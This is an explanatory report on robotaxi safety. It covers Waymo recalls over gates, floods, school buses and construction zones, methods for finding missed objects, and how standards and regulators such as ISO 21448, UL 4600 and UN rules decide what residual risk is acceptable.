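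The gates and chains are the closest match to the plywood wave, since they are solid objects in the car's path. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the objects. Such objects are familiar from car parks and could have been foreseen, yet 23 months passed between the first listed collision and the release of the final software. Waymo wrote that it had identified the problem internally before NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and that updates were already in progress. If so, the company took much longer to repair the problem than to notice it.

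Feedback was fastest in the case of the flooded road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the road might be impassable, and drove on at a lower speed. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving for all 3,791 affected vehicles at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. To do this, Waymo needed to know where floods were likely, but it did not need to understand the software's error in detail. It could not have used a map in the same way to avoid fallen scenery.

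### A school bus problem that outlasted its fix

Waymo introduced the school bus problem in a software release, as the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

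Waymo's field monitoring detected an event on 22 September, soon after the broad rollout, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigated why such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The whole fleet had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event, compared with 20 weeks in the example above.

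Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after the company said it had updated their software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five such incidents in November. Some of these could have happened before the rollout was complete, but that can't explain later incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

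A likely explanation is that the fix removed only one of several causes of the behavior. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging but does not prove that the cars now stop reliably, because a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation and much of the period fell in the summer holidays. Waymo also said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, but soon afterward it had to explain more violations.

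### Construction zones and repeated corrections

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News. The first construction zone event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) came about five months later, on 11 April 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

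Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote assistants to help. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Another update on 6 November was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

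Waymo made corrections in April, June and November, and its cars entered closed lanes again after each one. The number of events also changed little. The June recall lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per construction zone could still have fallen substantially, because the fleet grew during the year and the two recalls may define events differently. That rate cannot be calculated because Waymo did not publish how many construction zones its cars passed safely.

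The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November without waiting for that calculation. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated incursions into active construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

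These events also came in clusters, which the simple formula leaves out. A construction site stays in place for hours, and cars with the same software may make the same mistake there one after another. Even a fix within a week would have come too late for the second to seventh cars on 18 May. To protect them, Waymo would have needed to recognize the first car's mistake within minutes or hours and close the lane to the rest of its fleet. Cars could share the location of the plywood wave in the same way, but only if the first car to hit it detected that something had happened.

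### Knowing whether a fix has worked

Developers can often check quickly whether a fix for a common problem worked, because the cars soon meet the same situation again. School buses are common enough that further violations appeared within weeks. Checking takes much longer for the hazard that a fleet meets on average once every 10 weeks. Even if the fix did nothing, the fleet would have a 37 percent chance of going 10 weeks without meeting the hazard again. Developers would have to wait for 30 weeks without an encounter before that chance fell to 5 percent, so confirming the fix would take longer than making it.

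Developers can get evidence faster by recreating the encounter in a simulator or on a test track. This tells them whether the car can handle that particular gate or flooded road, but they still have to show that it can handle similar ones. For the gates and chains, Waymo reported that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of collisions but gave no rate before or after the change. The last listed collision, on 11 December 2024, happened while the update was still rolling out, so it doesn't show whether the update reduced collisions.

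A short run of harmless events is also weak evidence of low danger. Nobody reported a collision in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November. If these events were independent, a collision risk as high as 24 percent per event would be consistent with this record at 95 percent confidence. For the 16 collisions with gates and chains, the same calculation allows an injury risk of up to 17 percent per collision. The true risks are probably lower, but the absence of harm in such small samples cannot show that.

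Another recall from November 2026 involved a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a Waymo car that followed an officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily hid the officer from view. After the collision, Waymo updated its cars to respond better to police and emergency workers directing traffic, and it completed the update on 6 November. This may well prevent other collisions.

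### Perception errors and planning errors

In much of this record, the cars perceived the situation but responded wrongly. The school bus errors were mainly in prediction and planning, since the cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus. The car at the flooded road had detected the water. Waymo attributed the gate collisions to both detection and response errors. In the construction zones, some cars failed to recognize the closure, while others may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

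Feedback can reveal a problem more easily when the car has detected the object involved. If a car detects a school bus and then passes it, the car's log contains both the bus and the decision to drive on. Engineers can search the whole fleet's logs for other cars that passed a bus with its stop arm out and notice if the rate is rising, as Waymo did. If the detector had never reported the bus, the same search would find nothing.

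Recalls are therefore a biased sample. They include hazards that led to a collision, a citation, a video or a log entry, and leave out misses that nobody noticed. The five cases give some evidence that feedback can find planning errors before they injure anyone. They give much less evidence about unrecognized objects. The only fairly close example is the gates and chains, and those events were recorded only after the cars hit them.

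### Who noticed

Waymo found the first known school bus event through its own monitoring, and it reports that it identified the gate problem before the regulator intervened. Its committee began reviewing the Phoenix construction zone events on 20 April, the day after five cars entered the zone. These cases are evidence that a company can detect some problems before they cause injuries.

People outside Waymo still contributed a good deal of evidence. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in response to a media report about one incident. According to NHTSA, the car in that incident first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near students who were getting off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November 2025, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district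 had documented. The district was clearly a source of evidence that did not depend on Waymo's software. Waymo's December filing listed 12 citations related to the software error. The two figures differ in what they count, since not every incident leads to a citation and some incidents may have had another cause.

Passengers and other drivers can notice problems too. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. In November, another driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway. These observers mostly notice visibly strange or illegal behavior, so they can easily spot a car in a construction zone but have little chance of spotting one that fails to detect a rubber mat.

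Regulators depend heavily on such reports. NHTSA's letter to Waymo in May 2024 listed seven collisions with gates and chains up to 25 April. Waymo later reported nine more, the earliest from 28 February, so NHTSA's list was missing at least one collision from that period.

### Misses that leave no record

A *silent miss* occurs when a car fails to detect an object and nothing in its own logs reveals the error. A car that hits the plywood wave will probably record a jolt. If the wave lies at the edge of the lane and the car passes within a few centimetres of it, the log shows an uneventful drive down an empty street. The next car may be slightly further to the right and hit it. Silent misses are the harmless encounters in the table above that nobody notices, and they can leave a hazard in deployed cars for years.

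Developers can find some unknown hazards by reanalyzing sensor recordings. The software in the car must identify what lies ahead in a fraction of a second, while a larger model in a data center can take minutes and use data the sensors recorded afterwards. An object that was a few faint points at 60 metres may be obvious at 5 metres, and developers can then trace it back through the recording to see when the car should have detected it. They can also compare recordings from several cars on the same street and investigate objects that only some of the cars detected.

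To search for missed objects with an offline model, the company must keep raw sensor data from ordinary drives. If cars upload recordings only after a collision, hard braking or a call for help, misses that led to none of these are lost before anyone can search for them. A company could instead keep a random sample of all driving. The offline model may still share the car's weakness, especially if engineers trained both on the same labels, and more computing cannot recover an object that the sensors did not register.

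Reports from road crews, police and the public can cover part of this gap, and comparing them with the offline analysis gives an estimate of how many objects both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose offline analysis finds 60 missed objects on certain streets, road crews report 50, and 30 objects are on both lists. The crews have then found half of the objects on the offline list. If they are just as likely to find objects that are not on that list, their 50 reports cover half of all the objects, so the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 80 objects, so both have missed about 20.

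The estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same objects, as they probably do with large ones. Both may miss a flattened sheet of dark rubber, which is hard for a lidar to detect and may not seem worth reporting to a road crew.

A company could measure its monitoring more directly by placing soft, harmless objects on a closed road and driving its cars past them. It would then count how many of the objects the cars miss are found by its analysts, who aren't told where to look. If the cars miss 50 objects and the analysts find 45 of them, the company can be 95 percent confident that its monitoring catches at least about 80 percent of misses of this kind.

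## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and by what measure

Good monitoring can show a company how many people its cars injure by hitting objects they did not detect, but someone still has to decide whether that number is low enough. Under both ISO 21448 and UL 4600, the company that wants to release a car also proposes how much harm from it is acceptable.

### Four principles for setting a limit

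According to Putze and colleagues, Clause 6 of ISO 21448 names four principles as valid grounds for a numerical criterion:

- *At least as good as existing systems*, or GAMAB, from the French phrase. A new robotaxi must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use.
- *Positive risk balance*. The robotaxi must cause less harm than human drivers would.
- *As low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The developer keeps reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost unreasonably much.
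- *Minimal endogenous mortality*, or MEM. A new technology may add only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace positive risk balance to a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission. The commission said that licensing automated systems could not be justified unless they promised to do less harm than human driving. If they did, it considered the technically unavoidable remaining risks acceptable. The German car industry has since made positive risk balance its main guide.

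Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) comes from railway engineering. In its usual form, it starts from a death rate of about 2 per 10,000 people a year and allows one technology to add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 per 100,000. In a city of a million people who share the risk equally, robotaxis could kill at most ten people a year. A fleet that causes one death per 200 million km and drives a billion km a year would kill five. If the fleet tripled, it would kill 15 and exceed the limit. It would not exceed a limit on deaths per kilometre that it had met before, because each car would be as safe as it was.

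Each principle requires different data. Betschinske and colleagues list mortality statistics for MEM, the criteria of comparable systems for GAMAB, an analysis of how much risk the system removes for positive risk balance, and feasibility studies for ALARP. They also work through an ISO example in which an emergency brake may activate wrongly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 such collisions, the brake may activate wrongly at most once per 2 million km. This limit is strict in that most false braking hurts nobody, but lenient in that the brake will not prevent every human collision the figure includes.

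For the plywood wave, the matching benchmark would be how often human drivers hit objects in the lane. Drivers who run over debris without damage have little reason to report it, so the statistics probably understate the human rate.

### Where two principles disagree

The table compares invented injury rates for human drivers and robotaxis on the same streets. The second detection channel, described earlier, finds solid shapes in the lidar points without classifying them.

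| Injuries per 100 million km | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Robotaxis with a second channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| From hitting objects in the lane | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From everything else | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Positive risk balance allows the company to release the robotaxis without the second channel, since they injure half as many people as human drivers do. ALARP may still require the channel. If 1,000 cars each drive 500,000 km in their lifetime, the channel prevents 1.5 injuries, and at $300 per car it costs $200,000 per injury prevented. If that is a reasonable price, the company has to install the channel regardless of how its cars compare with human drivers.

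With unknown hazards, ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) can allow a release that positive risk balance forbids. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) calls it practically impossible to identify every functional insufficiency and triggering condition, and proposes ALARP as the rule for when to stop looking. For example, robotaxis might cause 3 injuries per 100 million km, of which 2.5 come from 100,000 kinds of rare object. Another $50 million of testing would let the developers fix 1 percent of the kinds. Over 5 billion km of service, this would prevent 1.25 injuries, at $40 million each. The developers could reasonably call further searching impracticable and release the cars. But if human drivers cause only 2 injuries per 100 million km, the release would fail positive risk balance.

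Under ALARP, developers can therefore stop searching sooner when the tail is heavier, even if most of the risk remains. They would still have to consider other measures, such as reducing the vehicle's speed. British safety practice combines ALARP with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. A developer who relies on ALARP for unknown objects needs such a limit, and the human injury rate is an obvious candidate.

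Whether the remaining risk is acceptable can also depend on how finely the developer divides it. The robotaxis without the second channel beat human drivers overall, but they are four times as likely to injure somebody by hitting an object. ISO's method evaluates each hazardous behavior separately, so the same cars would fail a criterion for failing to brake even though they meet one for the whole vehicle. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes that developers use both "global" and "scenario-based" criteria. They would check the global criteria with operational data and apply the scenario-based ones to known and unknown scenarios.

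### Harm to particular road users

According to Putze and colleagues, Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires the residual risk to be below the acceptance criteria and also rules out any known scenario in which particular road users could face an unreasonable risk. The second condition partly protects road users whose risk is high even when the average is acceptable.

The road workers in yellow show why a lower average risk isn't enough to meet this condition. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, including 5 of its 500 road workers. Robotaxis then replace all the cars and injure 500 people a year, but their detector often misses people in yellow, and 25 of the injured are road workers. Total injuries have halved, but a road worker's yearly risk of injury has risen from 1 percent to 5 percent. Making passengers even safer wouldn't make up for that, because the condition concerns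 the road workers' own risk.

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, takes the same idea to an extreme with a thought experiment. US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman does not expect this to happen, but it is an effective counterexample to the view that fewer deaths are always enough.

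ISO's condition covers only known scenarios. Developers who have never tested their detector on people in yellow don't know of a scenario that endangers road workers, so the condition does not stop them. It constrains them less than it would if they had tested and found the problem. Closing this gap would take a separate test for each group of pedestrians. If cars meet road workers a hundredth as often as other pedestrians, testers must drive a hundred times as far to meet as many road workers.

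Other bodies have proposed protections that omit the word "known". Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report on ethics, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Somebody would have to name the categories in advance. If analysts compare robotaxis with human drivers for 200 groups, and both are equally safe for every group, about ten groups will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level.

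### The case against "absence of unreasonable risk"

Koopman also argues that the absence of unreasonable risk is too weak a goal by itself, partly because of how regulators use the phrase. As Koopman and Widen describe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA checks for compliance with specific vehicle standards and looks for defects that it can connect to a pattern of losses. Historically, it has not considered whether a vehicle's total risk is higher or lower than a human driver's. A car can therefore crash more often than any other model and still count as safe enough if nobody can identify a particular reason for the crashes.

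Koopman gives the example of a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. Its cars would show slightly poor judgment in many situations, so there would be no single fault for a recall to fix. If such cars replaced most older and more careful drivers, the roads would become more dangerous.

If 200 people are injured in collisions with 200 different kinds of rare object, an investigator who sorts the crashes by object will find no pattern. One weakness in the detector may have caused many of the crashes, but the investigator would need the company's data to see that. A regulator who looks only for patterns is therefore likely to miss a heavy tail of rare hazards.

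This criticism applies more to recalls than to ISO 21448. A developer can satisfy the standard with an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle, such as positive risk balance, which Koopman's fleet of 18-year-olds would fail. But the standard doesn't require that criterion, or any numerical one.

Koopman would replace the single goal with several constraints, using the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*: a design must reach an acceptable level on every count, and a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The constraints include:

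- no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles cause
- an ability to avoid crashes like that of a competent commercial driver
- no substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls
- compliance with the rules of the road, except for justifiable deviations
- no behavior that would count as negligent in a human driver

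These would catch the problem with the road workers and the school-zone deaths. They also require six decisions instead of one, since somebody has to say how much extra risk is "substantial" and which deviations are justifiable. That is a drawback, though the single goal also involves these decisions without stating them.

### Whether a standard could set the number

Koopman and Widen also note the latitude that UL 4600 gives the author of a safety case. The standard could limit this latitude by setting a number for acceptable risk. The objection is that any fixed number would be arbitrary, because it would mean different things for different technologies and places.

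Koopman and Widen's own figures support the reply. Their 2024 paper on net risk puts road deaths at about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A limit of one death per 100 million miles would require robotaxis to be 26 percent safer than the American average, but would let them be almost twice as dangerous as the British average. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the turnpike.

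The vehicle used for comparison matters too. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines positive risk balance against a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. Koopman and Widen point out that an average American car is 12 years old and lacks many safety features. In one of their examples, robotaxis have 10 percent fewer fatal crashes than the existing fleet, but only because every robotaxi has automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is worse than a person driving the same vehicle. They call this a *risk subsidy*.

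Public opinion doesn't provide an obvious number either. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. They contrast this with a 2017 report that popularized the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers.

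*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) summarizes the prevailing view that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. This is a good objection to a universal figure, but it does not justify leaving the whole choice to the developer. A standard could instead prescribe how to set the figure, for example by requiring at most half the injury rate of sober drivers in recent cars on the same roads. The number would then vary by place, and a developer couldn't weaken the requirement by including drunk drivers in the comparison. UL 4600 refers to ALARP but prescribes no such method.

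Later ISO documents call for more explicit criteria. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for the safety of automated driving systems. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) reports that a draft called for acceptance criteria "for each known source of harm", stated for the particular use and ODD. A developer following the draft would have to write down a criterion for hitting objects in the lane. The quoted wording does not cover unknown sources of harm, although a broad source such as "solid objects" would include the plywood wave. ISO published the specification in 2025, and the final wording may differ.

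ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional document from December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on developing AI components for road vehicles, including their training data, and on arguing that these components are safe. For the detector that misses the wave, a developer following this guidance would examine which objects the training data left out. The developer still needs a risk limit for the whole vehicle before deciding how many misses to allow the detector.

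### How Waymo makes the decision

Waymo's staff have described the company's method in two papers. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues make the absence of unreasonable risk the top-level goal of Waymo's safety case. They divide hazards into architectural ones, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement; behavioral ones, such as driving too close to others; and operational ones, such as badly secured cargo. They call turning unknown hazards into known ones "discovery".

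Favarò and colleagues' method assumes that developers can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards. This is fairly reasonable for a list of broad vehicle behaviors, such as coming too close to an object, but unrealistic for a list of the objects themselves. They call their work a methods paper, not a results paper, and it gives no estimate of the risk from undiscovered hazards.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo says it uses to review each release. They range from cybersecurity to how often cars stop improperly. Five bear most directly on unknown hazards:

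| Criterion | What Waymo says it examines | Connection to unknown hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collision rates by severity, compared with an adjusted human benchmark | Counts collisions whatever their cause |
| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury | Reviewers judge how well the company can shrink the unknown part, for example from the rate at which new scenarios turn up |
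| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug | The review considers how novel a bug is |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behavior | Can reveal requirements that nobody wrote |
| Field safety | New sources of risk in service | The company can suspend all or part of the service |

Encouragingly, Waymo looks at the rate at which new dangerous scenarios turn up, which is close to the measure of surprises discussed earlier. But the judgment based on it is qualitative, and the paper gives neither the rate nor any target, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo would accept one new scenario a month or one a year. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which metrics to use.

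Waymo also doesn't calculate a total risk from all twelve criteria. The 2025 paper says that such different sources of harm can't yet be added up in a purely numerical way, so people combine the results by judgment. The specialist in charge of each method writes a report, and a committee of senior leaders recommends a decision. A Safety Board, which approves the targets beforehand, makes the decision. Waymo's safety case team is separate from the people who run the methods, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

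The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It sets how far the fleet may drive, divides that distance among cities and introduces the software in stages. A mileage limit helps against unknown hazards because it works without anyone having to identify them. If undiscovered objects raised the injury rate to 4 per 100 million km, a fleet limited to 5 million km would be expected to cause 0.2 injuries before reaching the limit.

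Koopman and Widen observe that when Waymo and its former rival Cruise talked publicly about safety, both mainly promoted a simpler measure, positive risk balance. In the 2025 paper, the comparison of collision rates with human drivers is only one of twelve criteria, and no criterion automatically overrides the others. The full set of criteria seems a better basis for a decision, but outsiders can check the collision-rate comparison more easily.

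Favarò and colleagues mention two other developers. Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has committed to validation of its safety determination. A published structure lets outsiders see which claims a company makes, but they would need the evidence to judge a claim about unrecognized objects. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should build the case that its cars are ready.

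### What the law requires

Regulators have given ISO 21448 some legal weight. According to Putze and colleagues, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. This requirement does not oblige manufacturers to follow it. The German regulation mentioned earlier goes further by accepting compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

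Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds this terminology clear enough for developers. But it notes that only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the system's ODD, and that neither regulation makes clear how to deal with concerns beyond net accident statistics, such as the risk to road workers.

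The UN adopted broader rules in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems over the whole life of an automated driving system and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The rules cover automation level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

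The rules set no single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarizes a proposed guidance text in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that text, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, and no approach is presumed to be best.

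Whether the collision with the plywood wave is acceptable could depend on which approach the manufacturer takes. A competent and careful driver would brake for the wave in daylight, so a manufacturer who compares behavior in individual situations would have to count the collision as a failure. One who compares injury rates could accept it as long as the cars did better overall. The approval authority then has to judge whether the manufacturer's explanation is good enough, so the company doesn't make the decision alone.

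The UN passed identical rules for self-driving cars under two international agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle produced in one country under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the others without further controls. If one country's authority took a lenient view of unknown hazards, the cars it approved would therefore end up on roads elsewhere. The regulation under that agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026, but officials expect it to be in January 2027.

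Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman and Widen note that the Law Commission, whose 2022 report preceded the Act, also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

The United States is not party to the 1958 agreement. The parallel rules, a global technical regulation, bind American manufacturers only if the government writes them into US law. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited public comment on the proposal. American law already defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk, but NHTSA has traditionally enforced this by looking for defects in vehicles on the road. A company that underestimates the risk from unknown objects may therefore not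 learn that NHTSA disagrees with its estimate until its cars have hit such objects.
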